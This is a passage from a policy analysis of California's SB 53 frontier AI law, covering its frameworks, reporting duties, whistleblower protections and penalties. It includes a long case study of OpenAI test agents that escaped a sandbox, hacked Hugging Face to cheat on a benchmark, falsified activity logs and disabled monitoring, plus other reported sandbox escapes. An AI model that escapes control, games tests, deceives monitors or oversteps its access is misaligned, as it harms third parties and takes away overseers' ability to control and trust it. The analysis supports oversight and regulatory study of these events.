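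The trade groups also objected that the bill ignored "small but malicious models", and they cited DeepSeek, as the governor's working group did. They directed most of this criticism at the $500 million revenue threshold. This was partly a mistake, because the definition of catastrophic risk has no revenue test, and it is the computation threshold that completely excludes small models.

In the July draft of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk applied to any foundation model from a large developer, including its smaller ones. That draft also required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if companies behind the frontier came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. The final law only acknowledges that such companies may come to pose that risk.

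The whistleblower section is a partial exception because its own definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". It therefore protects an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models. It does not protect employees of a company that has never started training a frontier model.

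Requiring a single incident has practical advantages. After a pathogen release or a cyberattack, investigators can try to establish what the model did and which safeguard failed. A gradual rise in suicides has many causes, and a developer would struggle to estimate in advance how many its model might contribute to. Lawmakers may not have time to respond to a pandemic, but they do have time to notice a gradual harm and respond, as Wiener hoped to do in 2024 with separate bills on discrimination and deepfakes.

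But the single-incident requirement also excludes some very large harms that are easy to trace. Suppose a model, acting alone, tricks a million people into sending it $2,000 each. It has stolen $2 billion, and the law's list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense," but its developer could still argue that these were a million small incidents. Large frauds often consist of many small thefts, so the requirement undermines part of the list. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have covered this case. Removing that phrase is hard to defend on grounds of traceability, because one model carrying out one plan is no harder to trace than one attack.

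Other harms build up without any crime. The committee's analysis uses three categories from Bengio's international report: malicious use, malfunctions, and the effects of widespread reliance on AI. Those effects include job losses, the concentration of market power, and hospitals or banks depending on the same few models. SB 53 covers parts of malicious use and malfunction but does not address reliance as such. European law has a broader concept of systemic risk. The committee also worried that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions, a harm that can't be measured in deaths or dollars.

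Reliance on AI can also lead to a sudden disaster. If a flaw in one model disrupted hundreds of hospitals on the same morning and 60 patients died, that might well be a single incident, but it would still not count as catastrophic because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control.

SB 53's closed list of routes tells developers what to test for, such as whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents or tries to avoid monitoring. Developers cannot design a test for SB 1047's "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and a company might reasonably complain if the state fined it for failing to anticipate a harm that lawmakers could not describe. SB 53's list can also cover some unforeseen harms. Evasion of control counts whatever the model does next, so a model that escaped and caused a disaster nobody had imagined could still meet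 the definition.

The list's bigger weakness is that it omits some easily foreseen dangers. If a group used a model's expert advice to build conventional bombs that killed 60 people, the attack would not count, because the bombs are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and humans directed the attack. It also would not count if a model running a water plant poisoned 60 people by adding the wrong chemical by mistake, because accidental poisoning is not murder or assault and the model has not escaped anyone's control. SB 1047 might have covered the poisoning, either as the equivalent of gross negligence or as another grave harm.

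California also has no regular process for extending the list. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can recommend changes to the legislature but cannot make them. The law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the thresholds and the list will stay as they are unless legislators take them up on their own initiative. They did so in 2026 with a proposal to add AI that designs its successors.

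## What SB 53 makes developers write, publish and report

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must keep a risk framework on its website, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within days. OpenAI is a good example for tracing these duties over a year because it has published a framework written for the law.

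In January 2026 it was also the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Anthropic had nevertheless published its own framework by then. SB 53 does not require a company to announce that the law covers it or publish how much computation it used, so outsiders often have to wait for companies to identify themselves.

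### The framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its framework on 28 May, nearly five months after the law took effect. The company already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which remains in use. The law requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The middle column below comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

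| Topic | OpenAI's answer | What the law leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practice | Two general standards for managing AI risk "inform" its approach | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Where each threshold lies, and how to test for it |
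| Safeguards | "Appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels | Which safeguards each threshold calls for |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | No release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | How much risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input | Whether to use any |
| Updating the framework | A yearly assessment and a public log of material changes | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
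| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, monitoring and strict limits on access | Which attackers the security must be able to stop |
| Critical safety incidents | A separate internal response plan, described in outline | How to look for incidents and investigate them |
| Internal governance | A board committee oversees material changes | Who has the power to stop a release |
| Risk from internal use | Assessment "in some cases", for models that might get around human oversight | Which internal uses to assess, and how often |

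OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons show how much freedom SB 53 leaves a developer. A model reaches the second tier when it gives people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. If OpenAI moved that baseline to 2026, when people could already get help from earlier models, a new model would seem to add less and might stay in the first tier. SB 53 would allow the change as long as OpenAI published and explained it.

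OpenAI gives no figure for an "acceptable" risk, and the law does not require one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in September 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could write that it accepts a 10 percent chance of a mass-casualty attack, follow its own procedures, release the model, and comply with SB 53. Other laws, such as negligence law, would still apply.

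SB 53 requires a developer to carry out its framework and publish the results of its assessments, so Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is a little unfair in saying that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". The statute contains no duty of care, although Brookings describes its catastrophic-risk standard as one that courts can evaluate. The legislature merely observed in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

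The duty to follow the framework is only as demanding as the promises in it. OpenAI could hardly break its statement that it "may" consult outside experts, but if it had promised an outside test of every model, skipping one would be a violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. California could counter this by requiring more detail, and the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

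A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a document separate from its SB 53 framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic said it would use a new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go further than the law. OpenAI has divided its policies similarly. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is probably not enforceable under that provision.

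OpenAI's framework also summarizes its safety policy for European regulators, and it covers some risks that SB 53 mostly leaves out, such as election interference and cyberattacks by people who use a model as a tool. California might be unable to penalize OpenAI for neglecting those parts of its framework, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. The framework is narrower than the law in one place, since its example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries.

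A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that its competitors do less. A company could loosen a safeguard on 1 June, release a model the same day, and publish the new framework on 30 June, as long as nothing it said in the meantime was misleading. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly", but the law still allows them to abandon commitments if they publish the change and a justification.

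### When a model is released

If OpenAI releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report before the release or at the same time. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. As a large frontier developer, OpenAI must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all of this in the model's system card.

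Nobody in government has to approve the report, and OpenAI may publish it at the same time as it releases the model. If the report showed that the model had reached OpenAI's highest tier for biological weapons, SB 53 would not stop the release, and only OpenAI's own framework might.

The law also requires much less detail than earlier proposals did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the removal of requirements to disclose testing as one way the law is narrower than SB 1047. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and to document the response. The final text requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

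SB 53 sets no common format or minimum set of tests, so readers may still be unable to compare two companies' models. The Assembly committee had complained that existing system cards vary so much in detail that some models may wrongly look safer than others, and the legislature called for "standardized" reporting in its findings.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each substantially modified version of a model. Because developers update their models often, the number of reports depends heavily on which changes count as substantial. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides this.

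### Reports that go to the state

A company may use a model internally, perhaps to write software, for months before releasing it. SB 53 requires no public report during that time, because a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. But a developer such as OpenAI must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. It must do so every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule it chooses.

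The word "any" gives developers some leeway. The law does not directly require an assessment every three months, so OpenAI might have nothing to send for a quarter in which its framework called for none.

An earlier draft would have made these internal-use assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential and exempts them from California's public records act. According to the Assembly committee, three trade groups still objected that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them. The law addresses the theft risk by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries, and its yearly report to the legislature covers only incidents.

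If OpenAI discovers a critical safety incident in August, it has 15 days from the discovery to report it to Cal OES through the online portal described in the agency's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Critical safety incidents are mostly limited to events that have already hurt someone. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and state whether it involved internal use.

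If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, OpenAI must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee believes the company must still report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing a developer to amend its report later, but does not require it to do so when new facts emerge. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event is reportable. Under OpenAI's process, staff investigate a possible incident and then analyze whether any law requires the company to report it. The public can use the same portal, although the office may choose not to review what they send. If the federal government adopts incident rules at least as strict as California's, the office can let developers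 follow those instead.

### Redactions and false statements

OpenAI may black out parts of its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The trade groups wanted permission to omit such information without justifying each redaction.

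The company initially decides which redactions are necessary. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 has no equivalent, but because of its five-year rule, the documents should still exist if the attorney general sues and demands them.

SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. These bans apply outside the required documents too, so an executive's false claim in an interview could violate them. They may also let the state enforce the voluntary policies to some extent, since a company that falsely claimed to be following one could be misleading the public about how it manages risk.

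In September 2025, in response to opposition, the legislature added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception protects honest mistakes, which are likely because tests often miss what a model can do. But it is hard to show that a developer lied about a danger if it never looked for that danger. If a developer ran only easy tests and reported them accurately, the attorney general would have to argue that the report as a whole was misleading.

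### Lighter duties for smaller developers

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to write a framework or send summaries of internal-use risk to the state. Its transparency report needs only product information, such as the languages the model supports, so it could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without disclosing whether it had tested the model for help with biological weapons. It must still report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines, and it may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers.

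### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's tests, and the legislature dropped the independent audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030. The state will therefore rely heavily on employees to report when a company has broken its framework or hidden a result.

Two sets of whistleblower protections apply. The first is California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a manager. LawAI points out that, because SB 53 is now part of the law, this protection covers any employee who reports that a developer has ignored its framework, made a misleading statement or failed to report an incident.

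The second set is new and covers dangers that may not be illegal. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need only "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists. LawAI notes that the definition of "covered employees" might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

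Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must send an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on its investigation, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. LawAI warns that a company could often guess who wrote an anonymous report, particularly if few people can use the channel, and that nothing explicitly forbids trying to identify the author.

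If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. LawAI expects employees could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long disputes over this because the new provisions do not mention compensatory or punitive damages.

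Much of the criticism concerns amendments that legislators made between 2 and 5 September 2025, just before the final votes. Earlier drafts had protected contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies, according to San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. The governor's working group had also recommended protecting them, but the final law excludes them. An outside tester who finds that a company has misreported test results therefore has no protection under SB 53, even though developers must report how far they relied on outside testers.

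SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, if they have reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. They do not have to prove that the disaster would happen. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt, unless they can accurately predict a catastrophe, which is mostly wrong. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy made a similar criticism, saying a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Her group had supported an early draft of the law.

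The high threshold is still a problem. LawAI worries that it will discourage people from speaking up, because an engineer can rarely tell whether a flaw would kill 49 people or 51. An engineer who expects a smaller disaster, or one outside the statute's list, has no protection unless the company has broken a law. San Francisco Public Press notes that federal laws for aviation, railroads and cars protect workers who report safety hazards in general.

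Senator Wiener told the outlet that protection would apply "before or after" harm, which is true for catastrophic risks. He said he could not recall why the late amendments were made, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the amendments, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

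This defense is weaker because SB 53 protects reports to the government and within the company, but not to the press. The reports that covered employees make under the new provisions are also exempt from the public records act. Covering contractors would have given more people a confidential way to warn the state without giving any of them a right to publish secrets.

### What a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the limit at $10 million.

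For the largest companies, $1 million is very little. If a developer had revenue of $50 billion a year, the sums would be:

- $1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.002 percent of a year's revenue.
- $50 billion ÷ 365 = about $137 million of revenue a day, or $5.7 million an hour.
- $1 million ÷ $5.7 million = 0.175 hours, or between 10 and 11 minutes of revenue.

The same share of a $50,000 salary would be one dollar. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

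Following a framework could cost a company more than $1 million, in which case Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that the company will not carry out its plan. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue had a framework that required it to delay an AI model expected to bring in 1 percent of that sum, each day of delay could cost it up to $1.37 million, more than the maximum fine for ignoring the framework once.

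The total could be higher, because the law does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, the ceiling would be $365 million, or 0.73 percent of the same developer's annual revenue. A lawsuit might also drive away customers or staff. Unlike the largest fines in SB 1047, SB 53's penalties can apply even if no one was harmed or in imminent danger.

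SB 53 requires the penalty to be scaled to the severity of the violation, which the trade groups overlooked when they called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose penalties. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid a critical safety incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

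## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of incident reporting

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had its first major public test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task with little human direction. The state office that receives incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one.

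### The breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers without open access to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

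About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events. The company later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

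The main dates:

- Late May: An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 11 July: Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasts about two and a half days.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose models were responsible. It has already told law enforcement.
- 19 July: A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation.
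- 20 July: OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly admits its role.
- 10 August: A state official testifies that SB 53 did not require a report.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR publish their findings.
- 16 November: California's attorney general sues OpenAI.

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. In every account it noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but the accounts of what OpenAI knew do not quite match. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but in August it dated the alert to three days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

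### The four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, listed here from the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

| Event | Harm required | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | No. The breach injured nobody. |
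| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm from that risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No. The damage was far too small. |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but the breach injured nobody. |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

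The definition covers any frontier model, so the main model's unreleased status did not affect whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both are on SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe, but they did not make the incident reportable. If the agents had disrupted a hospital and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control.

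Under the first category, if a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft led to an injury, which could be months later.

### Whether the agents' deception was reportable

The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone gets hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) break it into three elements and find each uncertain. They wrote in July, and some of the evidence has changed since.

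First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so by getting around OpenAI's restrictions, but might also have used every means available to finish the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August METR reported that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their activity, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The breach therefore probably meets this element. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, not the people supervising it, but OpenAI was running the test, and anyone monitoring an agent relies on the records of its activity.

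The statute also requires that the deception occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower. The exclusion would cover a test in which researchers gave a model the chance to disable its monitor to see whether it would. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned software, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company. Some of the earlier misconduct occurred during training, which was not an evaluation.

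An April test at Anthropic, which KQED also describes, shows how hard the exclusion can be to apply. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had not asked for that last step, so the exclusion might not cover it.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries and little financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths.

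There is a reasonable argument that the breach did demonstrate an increased risk. SB 53 does not say what the risk must have increased from. If the comparison is with what the developer believed beforehand, an event that surprises the developer is good evidence of an increase. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' capabilities now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The word "demonstrates" also fits an event that reveals a danger without causing much harm itself. If a small breach could never meet this element, the fourth category would cover little that the other three do not.

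OpenAI and the state could therefore plausibly disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena object to a test that creates this kind of dispute. Determining whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous requires the information that a report is supposed to provide.

### The August hearing

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state privacy and consumer protection hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

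The spokesperson's explanation is true, and there are good reasons for the limit. If a criminal tricked an AI company's payroll department into sending money to the wrong account, a report would teach the state's AI safety officials nothing useful. The governor's working group had recommended starting with a narrow list for similar reasons. But Hugging Face's attackers were OpenAI's own models, acting without human direction, and the legislature had singled out that conduct as a possible cause of catastrophe. Lawmakers also wanted to hear about some dangerous events before they caused injuries, as the fourth category shows. The spokesperson did not explain why the breach was not one of those events.

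Snow also testified 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. That evidence is directly relevant to the deception category and could have justified a reassessment.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Office of Emergency Services has no power under the law to inspect companies' records, so if the state receives no reports, it is difficult to tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies have interpreted the categories narrowly.

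Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the statute's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to initiate any change to it. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way. Those states would have to amend their laws too.

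### What a report would have contained

If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, assuming discovery means the day it made the connection to Hugging Face. A few sentences might have covered the basic facts that SB 53 requires. The report would have gone to the state, and KQED points out that this is different from telling the public.

OpenAI voluntarily published far more than this. Its technical report is 37 pages long and METR's analysis is 91, according to Fortune (2026). Arnold and Llerena list the questions a useful report should answer, and the table compares some of them with what SB 53 requires.

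| Question | Would SB 53 have required an answer? | What became public anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Did the incident involve internal use? | Yes | It happened during an internal test. |
| How did the agents get out? | Only in outline | OpenAI described the flaws they used. |
| Were there earlier warning signs? | No | A team had noticed some in late May. |
| How long did detection take? | No | OpenAI's alert came eight days after agents began running code at Hugging Face. |
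| Was monitoring adequate? | No | OpenAI had not used its main monitoring system on this test. |
| When and how will testing restart? | No | OpenAI announced new controls and kept its largest training run on hold. |

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A regulator would want to know this, but OpenAI could have left it out of its report and still complied with the law.

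A drawback of voluntary disclosure is that the company decides what to disclose. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet.

### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior. The three spent six days at the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they analyzed over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

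OpenAI limited the researchers' review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems, and the warning signs in May. Almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The review also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans for fixing the problems. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. They could describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

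OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledged that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

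None of this makes METR's findings unreliable. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the public would probably not know that the agents had falsified records. But the investigation could not establish what OpenAI knew and when, which is the most important question for regulation and one that Nathan Calvin of Encode raised with Mission Local. An investigator with legal powers could ask that question without OpenAI's permission.

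### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the breach is probably right as far as reporting goes. The bill would have made a model's unrequested action reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, without requiring proof of deception. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack test software, and they attacked another company instead. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, much as it could under SB 53, but SB 1047's damage threshold was half as high.

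An earlier report might not have helped much in this case. SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline, and OpenAI went public the day after it linked its models to the attack. The deadline would have made much difference only if it had applied to the unauthorized internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach.

The bill's duties of reasonable care, security and yearly outside audits are more relevant to whether the breach would have happened. A court might well have asked why the company ran a hacking test with its main monitoring system off. But the bill's ban on using unreasonably dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it did not clearly forbid a test like this one. Calvin makes the argument more cautiously than Wiener, saying that with SB 1047 in place, California "could have started to work around things like setting up mandatory audits".

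Wiener's view of SB 53 seems to have shifted as more information came out. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not done. By September, Mission Local counted him among those who thought losing the original bill had been a mistake.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Because SB 53 had produced no report, state officials turned to older laws. In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who spoke up, and stop such tests until it could show they were safe. Alabama's attorney general, who signed the letter, then opened a separate investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama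 AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance statute. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

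*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the most important allegation for incident reporting. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, the public knew about no more than a third of the cases, even after a summer in which OpenAI published more about its failures than any law required.

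Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A subpoena is much more powerful than SB 53's reporting duty, but apparently it did not get him everything he wanted either.

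OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. Incidents at other companies give some support to his complaint about being singled out, but it is a weak defense of OpenAI's precautions, because a company that knows about a common danger has more reason to guard against it.

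The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

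Boone's account of the complaint also mentions an incident that may fit SB 53 better than the breach does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the main question would be how much the behavior increased catastrophic risk.

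### Other incidents and near-miss reporting

After OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' working systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events.

Some incidents happened at outside testers. On 28 July the UK government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI models it was evaluating had been making unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The next day Irregular, a private testing company, notified OpenAI of another incident. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, so the state would depend on testers telling the developer and the developer telling the state.

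Earlier evidence suggested that such incidents were common. In May 2026, METR published a study of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes and trying to cover their tracks. The companies had shared this information voluntarily.

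Many of these were near misses, events that did little damage but could have done much more in other circumstances. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report them. Developers would report theft of a model, loss of control, and events that reveal unexpected model abilities in biology or hacking or a failure of the company's security, even if nobody was hurt. Deception could still trigger a report but would no longer be required for one.

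In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A duty to report any such escape would have given the team a reason to tell the company's lawyers and senior staff. The duty might still have failed if the team had considered the episode too minor to mention, so the rule would have to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

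Arnold and Llerena would let companies report most near misses periodically and send only a brief notice while an urgent incident is still under way. This would help answer the usual objection that a wider duty would overwhelm the state with trivial reports and distract engineers during an emergency. Even 80 incidents at one company would be manageable in a quarterly report. They would also let companies combine and anonymize some reports so that developers don't suffer for looking hard for problems and finding them, but this would make it harder for the state to tell which company needed attention.

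They also want to give agencies a narrow power to write rules about what companies must report. Officials could then add new kinds of incidents, or drop ones that were no longer useful, without waiting for the legislature. Investigative powers would let an agency ask follow-up questions after a serious event, when it has a better idea of what it needs to know. The agency would need expert staff or outside auditors to interpret the answers. It would also need permission to share them with federal officials, who are better placed to deal with national security threats.

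OpenAI itself called for a stronger SB 53 in August, Fortune (2026) reported. In early September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development, with outside parties to verify it. They did not want the agreement to replace legislation. In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act.

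## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published risk assessments show

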